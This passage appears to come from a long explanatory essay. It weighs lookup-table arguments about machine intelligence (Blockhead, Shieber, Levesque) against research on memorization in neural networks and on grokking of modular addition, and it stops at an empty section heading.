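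The remaining step is to find the largest possible *S*. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, generously assumes a machine that fills the whole universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^−35 meters. If the speakers talk at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second, the machine could handle 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and therefore much larger, the machine would gain only 0.6 seconds.

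Most of this store would be useless, however, because signals from its far parts would take billions of years to arrive. In a test of about 37 seconds, the machine can use only what it has stored within 37 light-seconds. A store of that radius holds enough for a test of about 27 seconds, and repeating the calculation with the shorter time barely changes the result. The maximum length of the test therefore does not depend on the size of the universe. If Shieber also limits storage by surface area, as the holographic principle requires, the maximum falls to about 18 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimeter, it is 5.6 seconds. He concludes that an exchange this short is not a Turing test.

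The number of words matters more than the number of seconds, since a slow typist would take longer to have the same conversation. At Shieber's speaking rate, eighteen seconds is sixty words and 5.6 seconds is about nineteen. By the same formula, a 40-gigabyte table would cover about eight words.

A machine that can talk sensibly for several minutes about whatever comes up is therefore almost certainly not a pure table. This doesn't show what the machine is instead, and Shieber says he has answered Block's objection to the test but has not shown that the test is a sufficient criterion for intelligence.

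### The Summation Room

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, tries to show that a machine that can't be a table must really have the ability it seems to have. He argues against the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle holds that he could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. Since nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, he considers addition instead.

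Levesque imagines a person who can't add being given a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. With Book A, he turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on through twenty levels until he finds the answer, without doing any addition. Book A would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, but by Levesque's count the universe has only about 10^100 atoms. Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for applying it column by column. Levesque argues that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition.

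Cases in between show that whether a system is adding depends on how much of the task its table covers. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 sums in all, which Levesque thought was about the limit of what engineers could build. The person uses the device repeatedly to work through the list, keeping track of carries. Levesque counts this as addition too, in a number system where each ten-digit number is a single digit. But if the task were only to add one pair of ten-digit numbers, the person could use the device once and would just be looking up the answer.

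Levesque concludes that when an addition task is too big for a table, the only alternative is to break the numbers into parts and combine the results, and that any procedure that does this deserves to be called addition. He then argues that if nobody can fake addition, nobody should expect to fake unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex.

Levesque's argument about sums is fairly convincing, although it benefits from his counting so many procedures as addition. The argument is weaker when extended to conversation, because a sum has one right answer, whereas most remarks have many acceptable replies, including vague or evasive ones. Rules that would be useless for sums might keep a conversation going for some time, and Levesque grants that tricks like ELIZA's can work when the conversation is limited enough.

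Aaronson reports a more general argument by other critics of Searle. They said we could explain how a compact, efficient program conversed like a person only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to go further and say that a program is sentient *because* it is compact, while a table with the same inputs and outputs is not. The argument doesn't need that step, because compactness can be good evidence of concepts and reasoning even if it isn't what makes a system intelligent. Whether compactness could be more than evidence is a question about description length, the number of bits needed to specify a program.

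### Dennett's amendment

In 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper, Daniel Dennett proposed making a limit of this kind part of the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued that intelligence must keep a search from exploding exponentially, with each further step multiplying the work. Under the amended definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly and does so in a way that avoids such an explosion.

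Block points out that this already concedes psychologism, because it sets a condition on how the system produces its replies. He also asks what "avert" means. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some variant of Blockhead might meet the definition. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might fail to meet it, since human minds may rely on methods that work only because the problems are short.

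Shieber offers a way out of this dilemma. He notes that Blockhead's storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and he proposes comparing a system's storage with the length of the conversations it can handle. Any system that can handle conversations well beyond the logarithm of its storage must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A pure table fails this condition even in a universe with infinitely divisible matter, because a bigger table also takes more storage. People meet it easily. Aaronson puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 10^14, and even if each stored 100 bits, the logarithm of the total would be only 53 bits, or about eleven words. The test doesn't depend on whether human methods would break down in a conversation that lasted for centuries.

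Block's other complaint is that the amendment is ad hoc. If the behaviorist adds a condition to exclude one counterexample, someone may find another that requires a further condition. Shieber answers that his condition has a clear rationale, because it excludes memorized replies, which are what seemed wrong with Blockhead. But Block has other counterexamples, the machines that calculate what a person would do from the person's particles, neurons or psychological mechanisms. A machine that can simulate someone for an hour might be able to do it for a decade with the same apparatus, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. It would therefore satisfy both Dennett's condition and Shieber's.

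To argue that such a machine doesn't think, Block imagines a robot double of a person. When asked "Who is your favorite philosopher?", the person reflects and says "Heraclitus." When the double is asked the same question, a mechanism inside it turns the question into a description of how it sounds. A tiny man who knows only Chinese then looks up the person's mental mechanisms in a Chinese manual and works out which noise the person would make. He has the robot make that noise, but he understands neither the question nor the answer. Block suggests that the robot simulates the person's thoughts without having them, and asks why replacing the tiny man with a computer would make a difference.

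The simulators are doubtful counterexamples to the amended definition, and much less persuasive than Blockhead, which is a strong counterexample to the original. The tiny man is only one part of the robot, and no single part of a brain understands the question either. Block warns in a footnote that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about the simulators goes too far, although its hedges might make it literally true.

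### Small trees and a bag of tricks

Block also describes a machine that might get around the physical limits. Blockhead replies perfectly, but people misread sentences, get bored, and ramble without listening. He suggests that a machine might do as well as most people by combining "a relatively small number of trees" with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. Its designers could also limit the test to Basic English, a simplified form of English with 850 words. He thinks many such tricks might save memory without making the machine any smarter. They would only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but perhaps long enough for the machine to simulate human conversation.

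Shieber's limit doesn't apply to this hybrid, because it isn't a pure table. McDermott objects that Block may use only a complete table in his argument, since "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If any programming technique can count as a trick, any program that converses is a table with tricks added, including one that deserves to be called intelligent. He suspects that people who believe a trivial program could pass have seen a simple chatbot and imagine that one ten times as long could get through an interview ten times as long. He says it is up to them to produce a program that is almost a table and still passes.

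McDermott is right that Block can't assume that the tricks add no intelligence. Whether they do depends on how they save memory. A machine that stores the judge's name and retrieves it when needed can use a single tree in place of a huge number that differ only in the name. It saves memory by keeping track of something the judge said. If Aunt Bertha rambles, giving the same speech whatever the judge says, many branches can share one continuation, but this saves memory by discarding the information that distinguished them.

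ELIZA did some of each. Besides using stock lines, it stored the user's remarks that contained the word "my" so that it could later ask whether something had to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

A compact system can therefore keep track of a conversation in some respects and only appear to in others. It can also store a great deal. Forty gigabytes is far too small for a table of all possible conversations, but at five bits per word it can hold about sixty billion words of perfectly compressed text.

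## Memorization inside neural networks

Memorization is the storage of individual training examples in a neural network's parameters, which then reproduce the right outputs for those examples but don't help with any others. To say that a network contains a lookup table is to say that its parameters work this way. Nobody can print out the stored answers as a list, because the parameters are numbers, and each of them may affect the answers to many inputs.

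### Labels that follow no rule

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a cat might have the label "truck". They then trained ordinary image networks on the result. No rule connects these pictures with their labels, so a network can beat chance on the training images only by memorizing the labels.

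The networks did this easily. Trained on the true labels, a network with about 1.65 million parameters classified every training image correctly, along with 86 to 89 percent of new images. Trained on random labels, the same network still classified every training image correctly but only 9.8 percent of new ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95 percent of a million random labels.

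Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000 parameters. The network in the proof is very close to a lookup table. It takes a weighted sum of each image's pixels, which puts every image at its own point on a line. Each image has its own unit, which switches on for that image and all the images further along the line. The units' outgoing weights can then be set in order, each correcting the total from the earlier units so that its own image gets the right label.

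These results mean that one can't tell from a network's design whether it has memorized its answers. *Understanding deep learning* used the same design and training method for both sets of labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that one can't explain a network's success on new images by supposing that it can express only simple functions, because it can express a table of random labels.

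A network can also learn general patterns from correctly labeled images while memorizing the randomly labeled ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fit all of them, and their accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels grew. Even a network trained only on random labels learns more than which label goes with each image. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that such training can help a network when it later learns from fresh images, although under some conditions it hurts.

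### Keys and values

In a transformer, the feed-forward layers are the obvious place to look for stored answers, since they typically hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each unit in these layers as a small memory with two parts. The key is a list of numbers that the unit compares with its input. The value is a list that it adds to the output. Leaving out a constant term, the layer computes

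FF(**x**) = *f*(**x** · **k**₁) **v**₁ + *f*(**x** · **k**₂) **v**₂ + …

Here **x** · **k** multiplies the input and the key number by number and adds up the results, and *f* replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the layer has three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The totals are 2, 1 and −2, and *f* changes the −2 to zero, so the layer outputs twice the first value plus the second. An exact lookup table with the same keys would return nothing, because it has no entry for (2, 1).

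The formula fits any feed-forward layer of this design, even one with random parameters, so the formula alone can't show that the layer stores anything. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. Evidence of storage has to come from what the keys match.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 units per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer matched text that ended in "substitutes", one in layer 13 matched text that broke off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. A key that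 responds to any text about television is more like a rule than an entry in a list, so "memory" here doesn't always mean memorization in the strict sense.

The values sometimes favored a suitable next word. One unit in layer 15 favored "part", which was the right continuation for 92 percent of the 50 texts that best matched its key, such as "owing in large part". In the upper layers, at most about 3.5 percent of the values ranked highest the word that followed their key's best match. That rate is thousands of times better than chance, but it means that few units store a pattern together with its exact continuation.

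The layer also usually combines partial matches from many units to make a prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of units in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit. When a unit's top prediction did match the layer's, the predicted word was often a very common one such as "the", or the text was only a few tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in individual units, which would be close to ordinary lookup.

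### Looking up athletes

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out, from start to finish, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. By switching off parts of the model and checking what still worked, they reduced the task to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 units. These layers receive the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the first name and one for the surname, and their output indicates the sport. The extracted model was right for 86 percent of the athletes in a filtered set.

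A unit couldn't pick out real basketball players just by adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but their scores would add up to the same total as those of the invented players "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A unit that responded to both real players would therefore also respond to at least one of the invented ones.

The simplest solution would be for each unit to detect a combination, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and then add everything the model knows about that person. The researchers derived three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed:

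- The five layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them made the model worse.
- The same units should matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers compared nine facts about Michael Jordan and found very little overlap, except between two facts that were both years.
- The units that directly affect the answer should combine the names themselves. Typically only about 23 percent of the combined effect arose in those units, and earlier layers had produced the rest.

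A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a distinct code, as a hash function does in ordinary software, and the later layers look up that code. Pure scrambling would treat famous and unknown names alike and reveal nothing about the sport. But known names produced stronger activity than unknown ones, and a probe for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers did largely break up the additive structure of the names, so they may mix scrambling with lookup. The researchers found this weaker version of the hypothesis very hard to refute.

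One unit did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made the model worse at recognizing baseball players. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

In a companion essay, the Google DeepMind team argues that a lookup computation may have no meaningful steps to find. In a pure memorization task, earlier examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for, for example, does little to help predict Donovan Mitchell's. The answer depends on being a particular athlete, such as Michael Jordan, rather than on properties that many athletes share, such as the first name George. A unit halfway through the computation might therefore output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and other arbitrary numbers for everyone else. Each unit is then its own lookup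 table, and training has adjusted these tables until their sum is right for every athlete.

Any network with a finite set of possible inputs can be described this way. But in a network that recognizes images, a unit's table may also have a much shorter description, such as "responds to a vertical edge on the left". The carry in school addition has a short description too. According to the essay, the table is the only description in pure memorization.

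Much of this argument follows from the definition of pure memorization, and it doesn't prove that recalling athletes' sports is a pure case. Names give some clue to the sport, and the essay describes many such tasks as "memorisation with rules of thumb". Forming English plurals is an example, since adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be memorized. The argument also shows only that a network can do the task without meaningful steps, and a network could still have them. For example, it could have a separate unit for each athlete, which would be easy to interpret, though wasteful.

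The study complicates Block's remark that the information processing in a lookup machine is "of the most elementary sort". The extracted model's task is almost entirely lookup, but its five layers build on one another's results, and disturbing the connections damages the answers. The model therefore has intermediate states that causally affect its answers, as the school method of addition does. This means that the richness of processing can't depend only on the number of steps between input and output. The carry in addition is useful because it means the same thing in every sum, and the researchers found no comparable intermediate state between an athlete's name and a sport.

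### How much a model can store

Measuring memorization is harder in language models than in image networks trained on random labels, because a language model may produce a sentence from its training data without having stored it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that can calculate doesn't need to have memorized the answer.

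Morris and colleagues define memorization in terms of compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that the text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so better predictions give a shorter code. To separate memorization from generalization, they subtract the bits that a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the data, would also save.

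With random data there is no general knowledge to subtract. The researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits. For a whole dataset,

bits memorized = total bits in the dataset − bits needed to encode it with the model's help.

Models memorized more bits as the datasets grew, until they reached a ceiling that depended on model size. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across models, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision wasn't used for memorization.

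Morris and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares their estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented biographies, and argues that Morris and colleagues used too little tuning and computing power to reach full capacity on large datasets. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Their models saw some random sequences far more often than others, and they counted a sequence as memorized only if a model predicted 90 percent of it correctly, which probably explains part of the difference. All three estimates are for particular training conditions, but none exceeds a few bits per parameter.

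If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, Pythia 12B can store about 5 gigabytes, far less than its parameters take up. At five bits per word, that is about eight billion words. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which would have room for one bit per 520 tokens. Such a model can't have memorized most of its training text, but it can have memorized passages that appeared many times. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that commercial models can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

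Limited capacity also affects what a model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized until they had nearly reached their capacity. With larger datasets, they memorized less about individual texts and predicted new text better, which the paper calls grokking. One explanation is that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common. With datasets this large, the models completed training texts correctly about as often as texts they had never seen, so completing a text correctly was no longer evidence of memorization.

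Nguyen and colleagues also investigated where a transformer stores what it memorizes. They trained one-layer models on one set of random sequences and then on another, by which point the models had forgotten the first set. When they restored the old feed-forward parameters but kept the new attention parameters, the models again predicted the first set better than chance. The feed-forward parameters therefore stored at least part of what the models had memorized about the first set, and attention that had adapted to the second set could still help retrieve it.

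A probe on the attention output could also identify which of many new sequences a model was processing. Although the task required only memorization, the attention part had learned a general way of identifying sequences, which made new ones easier to store. After the switch, models memorized the second set faster than the first, and the largest learned some sequences from a single presentation.

### Removing what the model memorized

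Language models do many things that are neither recitation nor reasoning from scratch. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested how much different abilities depend on the parts of a network most involved in memorization. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises when researchers shift the network's parameters slightly in some direction.

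For one memorized example, some directions are very steep, because a small change along them destroys the stored answer. But each memorized example has its own steep directions, so these look almost flat when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter to many examples remain steep on average. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the flattest directions from the feed-forward parts of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

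Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4 percent. Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
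| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model's recall of facts declined most for the rarer kinds. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities stayed about the same.

The same method worked well on an image network that had learned random labels for 10 percent of its training images. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for about 82 percent of those images. Afterwards it gave the random label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. The network had never seen the true labels of these images, so it must have been able to recognize many of them from what it had learned elsewhere, but its memory of the random labels overrode the right answer.

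The results for the language model are harder to interpret. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than memorized passages. The drop in arithmetic might mean that the model had memorized sums, or that it calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which. A direction that matters to few inputs could belong to a stored entry or to a specialized algorithm. The table does show that the model's logical reasoning depends much less on these directions than its recitation does.

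### Adding a table on purpose

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more lookup at the expense of other parts, using a module called Engram developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If lookup were only a substitute for reasoning, this should make the model reason worse. They argue that transformers waste several layers on recognizing fixed phrases. In one example from earlier research, a model that reads "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents "Wales" as a country in its first layers, then as part of a royal title, and only in the sixth layer as the name of a particular woman.

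Engram works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far.
2. A fixed formula turns each of these short sequences into several positions in a large table.
3. It fetches the lists of numbers stored there, which training has set.
4. It compares them with the model's current internal activity and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't fit the context, the number is close to 0.
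5. It adds the result to the residual stream, and the remaining layers continue from there.

Engram always maps the same three tokens to the same positions in its table, whatever came before them, whereas a feed-forward layer looks for similar keys. The table can't have a separate position for every possible triple of tokens, so different triples sometimes share one. Engram uses several positions for each triple to limit the resulting confusion.

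Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, run for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on the same text. One had 72 selectable experts. The other had 55, and a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of the rest. The model with the table scored 50.7 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 48.8 percent for the model without it. It also scored higher on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9 percent compared with 50.9), and on MATH, a set of competition problems (30.7 percent compared with 28.3).

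In smaller experiments, models performed best when the table held about 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Enlarging the table further, which left fewer experts, made predictions worse because storage couldn't replace the experts' computation.

The researchers think the table does work that the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more layers for reasoning. As evidence, they compared the internal activity of the two models on the same names. Activity in layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to activity in about layer 12 of the other. The model with the table also settled on its final predictions earlier. These are measures of similarity, so they don't prove that the saved layers caused the gains in reasoning, but they fit that explanation well.

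Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the trained model. The model then kept 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Some of the loss may come from running a model without a part it was trained to rely on, but that can't easily explain why the loss was so much greater on the factual tests.

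### From exact tables to memory in use

An exact table such as Blockhead's has no answer for an input without its own entry. A feed-forward layer always produces an answer by blending the values of the keys that the input partly matches, though the answer may be wrong. The networks that learned random labels also assigned a class to every new image, and were right about a tenth of the time. One could call such a memory a fuzzy lookup table, although a key that matches every text about television also covers texts that were never stored.

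A retrieved entry can be an intermediate step in a wider computation instead of the final answer. The IBM 1620 used its stored sums to compute longer ones, and Engram fetches an entry for "Princess of Wales" that later layers can use to answer a question about her. Such a system can retrieve entries by exact lookup while the procedure that uses them applies to new cases.

Merullo and colleagues give an example in which editing the model seems to have impaired the final addition but not the steps leading to it. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original model and the edited one correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220.

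## A network that moves from memorization to an algorithm

A network can first memorize its training examples and only much later learn a procedure that also works for new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called this delayed change "grokking", after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

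Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. In one experiment, a network trained on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could learn how numbers are related only from the problems. Its accuracy on the training problems was close to perfect in under 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, and came close to perfect only after almost a million steps.

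Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830. After about 1,400 passes through these pairs it had memorized them, but its accuracy on the other pairs was still low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes.

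### Adding on a circle

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hour hand returns to the same position every twelve hours. Adding two numbers modulo 12 therefore amounts to turning the hand through one angle and then another. The trained network does the same on a circle with 113 positions.

It describes a position on the circle by its cosine and sine. For numbers *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the procedure is:

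1. Turn *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* into cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle the hand moves for each step from one number to the next.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
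3. Give every possible answer *c* the score
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).
4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The procedure needs no separate step to find the remainder, because adding 113 only adds a full turn.

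The sum 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock is easy to do by hand. With a frequency of 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and the 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sine of the sum = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 score only slightly less, at 0.87. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With a frequency of 5, each hour moves the hand 150 degrees, so 2 scores 1 again while 1 and 3 score −0.87. The totals are then 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbors, and at most 1 for anything else.

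The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. Other networks learn different ways of combining the positions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one abstract algorithm. They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a few are enough for a modulus of 113.

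The identities in step 2 require multiplication, and attention does some of it. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by a weight, and in two of the four heads the weight and the information depend on the same frequency. To set the weight, the head starts from a stored score for each number, which Nanda and colleagues call "just a lookup table". The network also looks up the positions in step 1, using a table with one entry for each of the 113 numbers. Like the IBM 1620, the network looks up small parts of a problem and computes the rest.

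### Testing the procedure

Nanda and colleagues found the procedure with Fourier analysis, which rewrites any pattern as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 frequencies possible with 113 numbers, the stored positions had substantial components at only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 feed-forward units, 433 followed mostly a single frequency. The layer's activity also contained the cosines and sines of *w*(*a* + *b*) that step 2 requires. For each of the five frequencies, they accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the relevant direction.

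To check that the network's answers depend on this activity, the researchers intervened in several ways:

- They removed one frequency at a time from the network's output. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the loss much worse, and removing any other frequency did no harm.
- They removed everything except the five key frequencies. The loss on unseen pairs fell by 70 percent.
- They removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activity that carry the cosines and sines of the sum. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers.
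- They replaced the activity of the 433 units with the values of a simple trigonometric formula. The loss rose by 3 percent and the accuracy didn't change.

The second result matters because, in most circuits, the parts researchers haven't explained might store some of the answers. The cosine formula leaves about 5 percent of the variation in this network's scores unexplained. But the network does better without the remaining frequencies, so they can't contain stored answers that it needs.

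Four more networks that started from different random parameters learned the same procedure. Each used three or four key frequencies, although the frequencies differed between networks. The researchers also trained networks with two layers and networks for other moduli. Every network they trained successfully with weight decay, a method that keeps parameters small, learned the procedure.

### What changes before the jump

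Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two versions of the loss to measure how much the network relied on those frequencies throughout the training run. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies, which shows how well the new procedure works alone. To compute the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely raise the loss of a network that relies on memorization.

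The run had three phases:

- **Memorization (passes 0 to 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The network learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network came to rely more and more on the circle, even for pairs it had already memorized.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The parameters shrank sharply as the network lost its memorized answers, and its loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

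For 8,000 passes, the usual measurements of training and test performance stayed almost flat while the network replaced one mechanism with another. During this time it had a general procedure but still did poorly on unseen pairs because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) puts it, "noise" from the memorized solution hampered the general one. Both mechanisms contributed to every answer.

### Why weight decay favors the algorithm

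A network that already gets every training pair right has no obvious reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay. It adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when all its answers are right, a network can reduce its prediction error by giving them higher scores, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. The best compromise is to rely on whichever circuit produces high scores from small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

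A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training data grow. A general circuit already gets the new pair right, so it doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical number of training pairs above which the general circuit becomes more efficient than the memorizing one. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorize. As the number of pairs grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach a given score, while networks that used the circle procedure did not.

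The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues took a network that had trained on all 12,769 pairs and got every one right, then continued to train it on a small subset of them. When the subset was small enough, the network's accuracy on the other pairs collapsed, in some cases to nearly zero, while it continued to get the pairs in the subset right. They call this ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to how small the subset had to be.

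Near the critical number, neither circuit should have much advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of the two. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with middling accuracy, such as 83 percent, on unseen pairs.

These reversals are impressive evidence for the theory, because hardly anyone would have expected them without it. They also show that weight decay favors whichever solution fits the training examples with the smallest weights, whether or not it generalizes. For a few hundred sums, that solution is memorization.

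But the critical number is less definite than the theory suggests. A network that had already grokked kept about 70 percent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept is oversimplified. Nanda and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 53 also seem to conflict with the theory, which predicts that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect which circuit a network ends up using. These networks never generalized with the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. The runs with the usual weight decay may have been too short, though.

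To explain the delay, the general circuit must develop more slowly than the memorizing one as well as being more efficient, and Varma and colleagues leave open why it develops more slowly. They showed in a simulation that these two conditions are enough to produce the late jump in accuracy. Both circuits in the simulation were lookup tables, one with the right answer to every problem and the other with right answers only to the training problems. The first was more efficient but slower to gain strength. A late jump alone therefore doesn't show that a network has switched from a table to an algorithm. For addition modulo 113, that conclusion depends on the evidence from inside the network.

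### Confirmations and corrections

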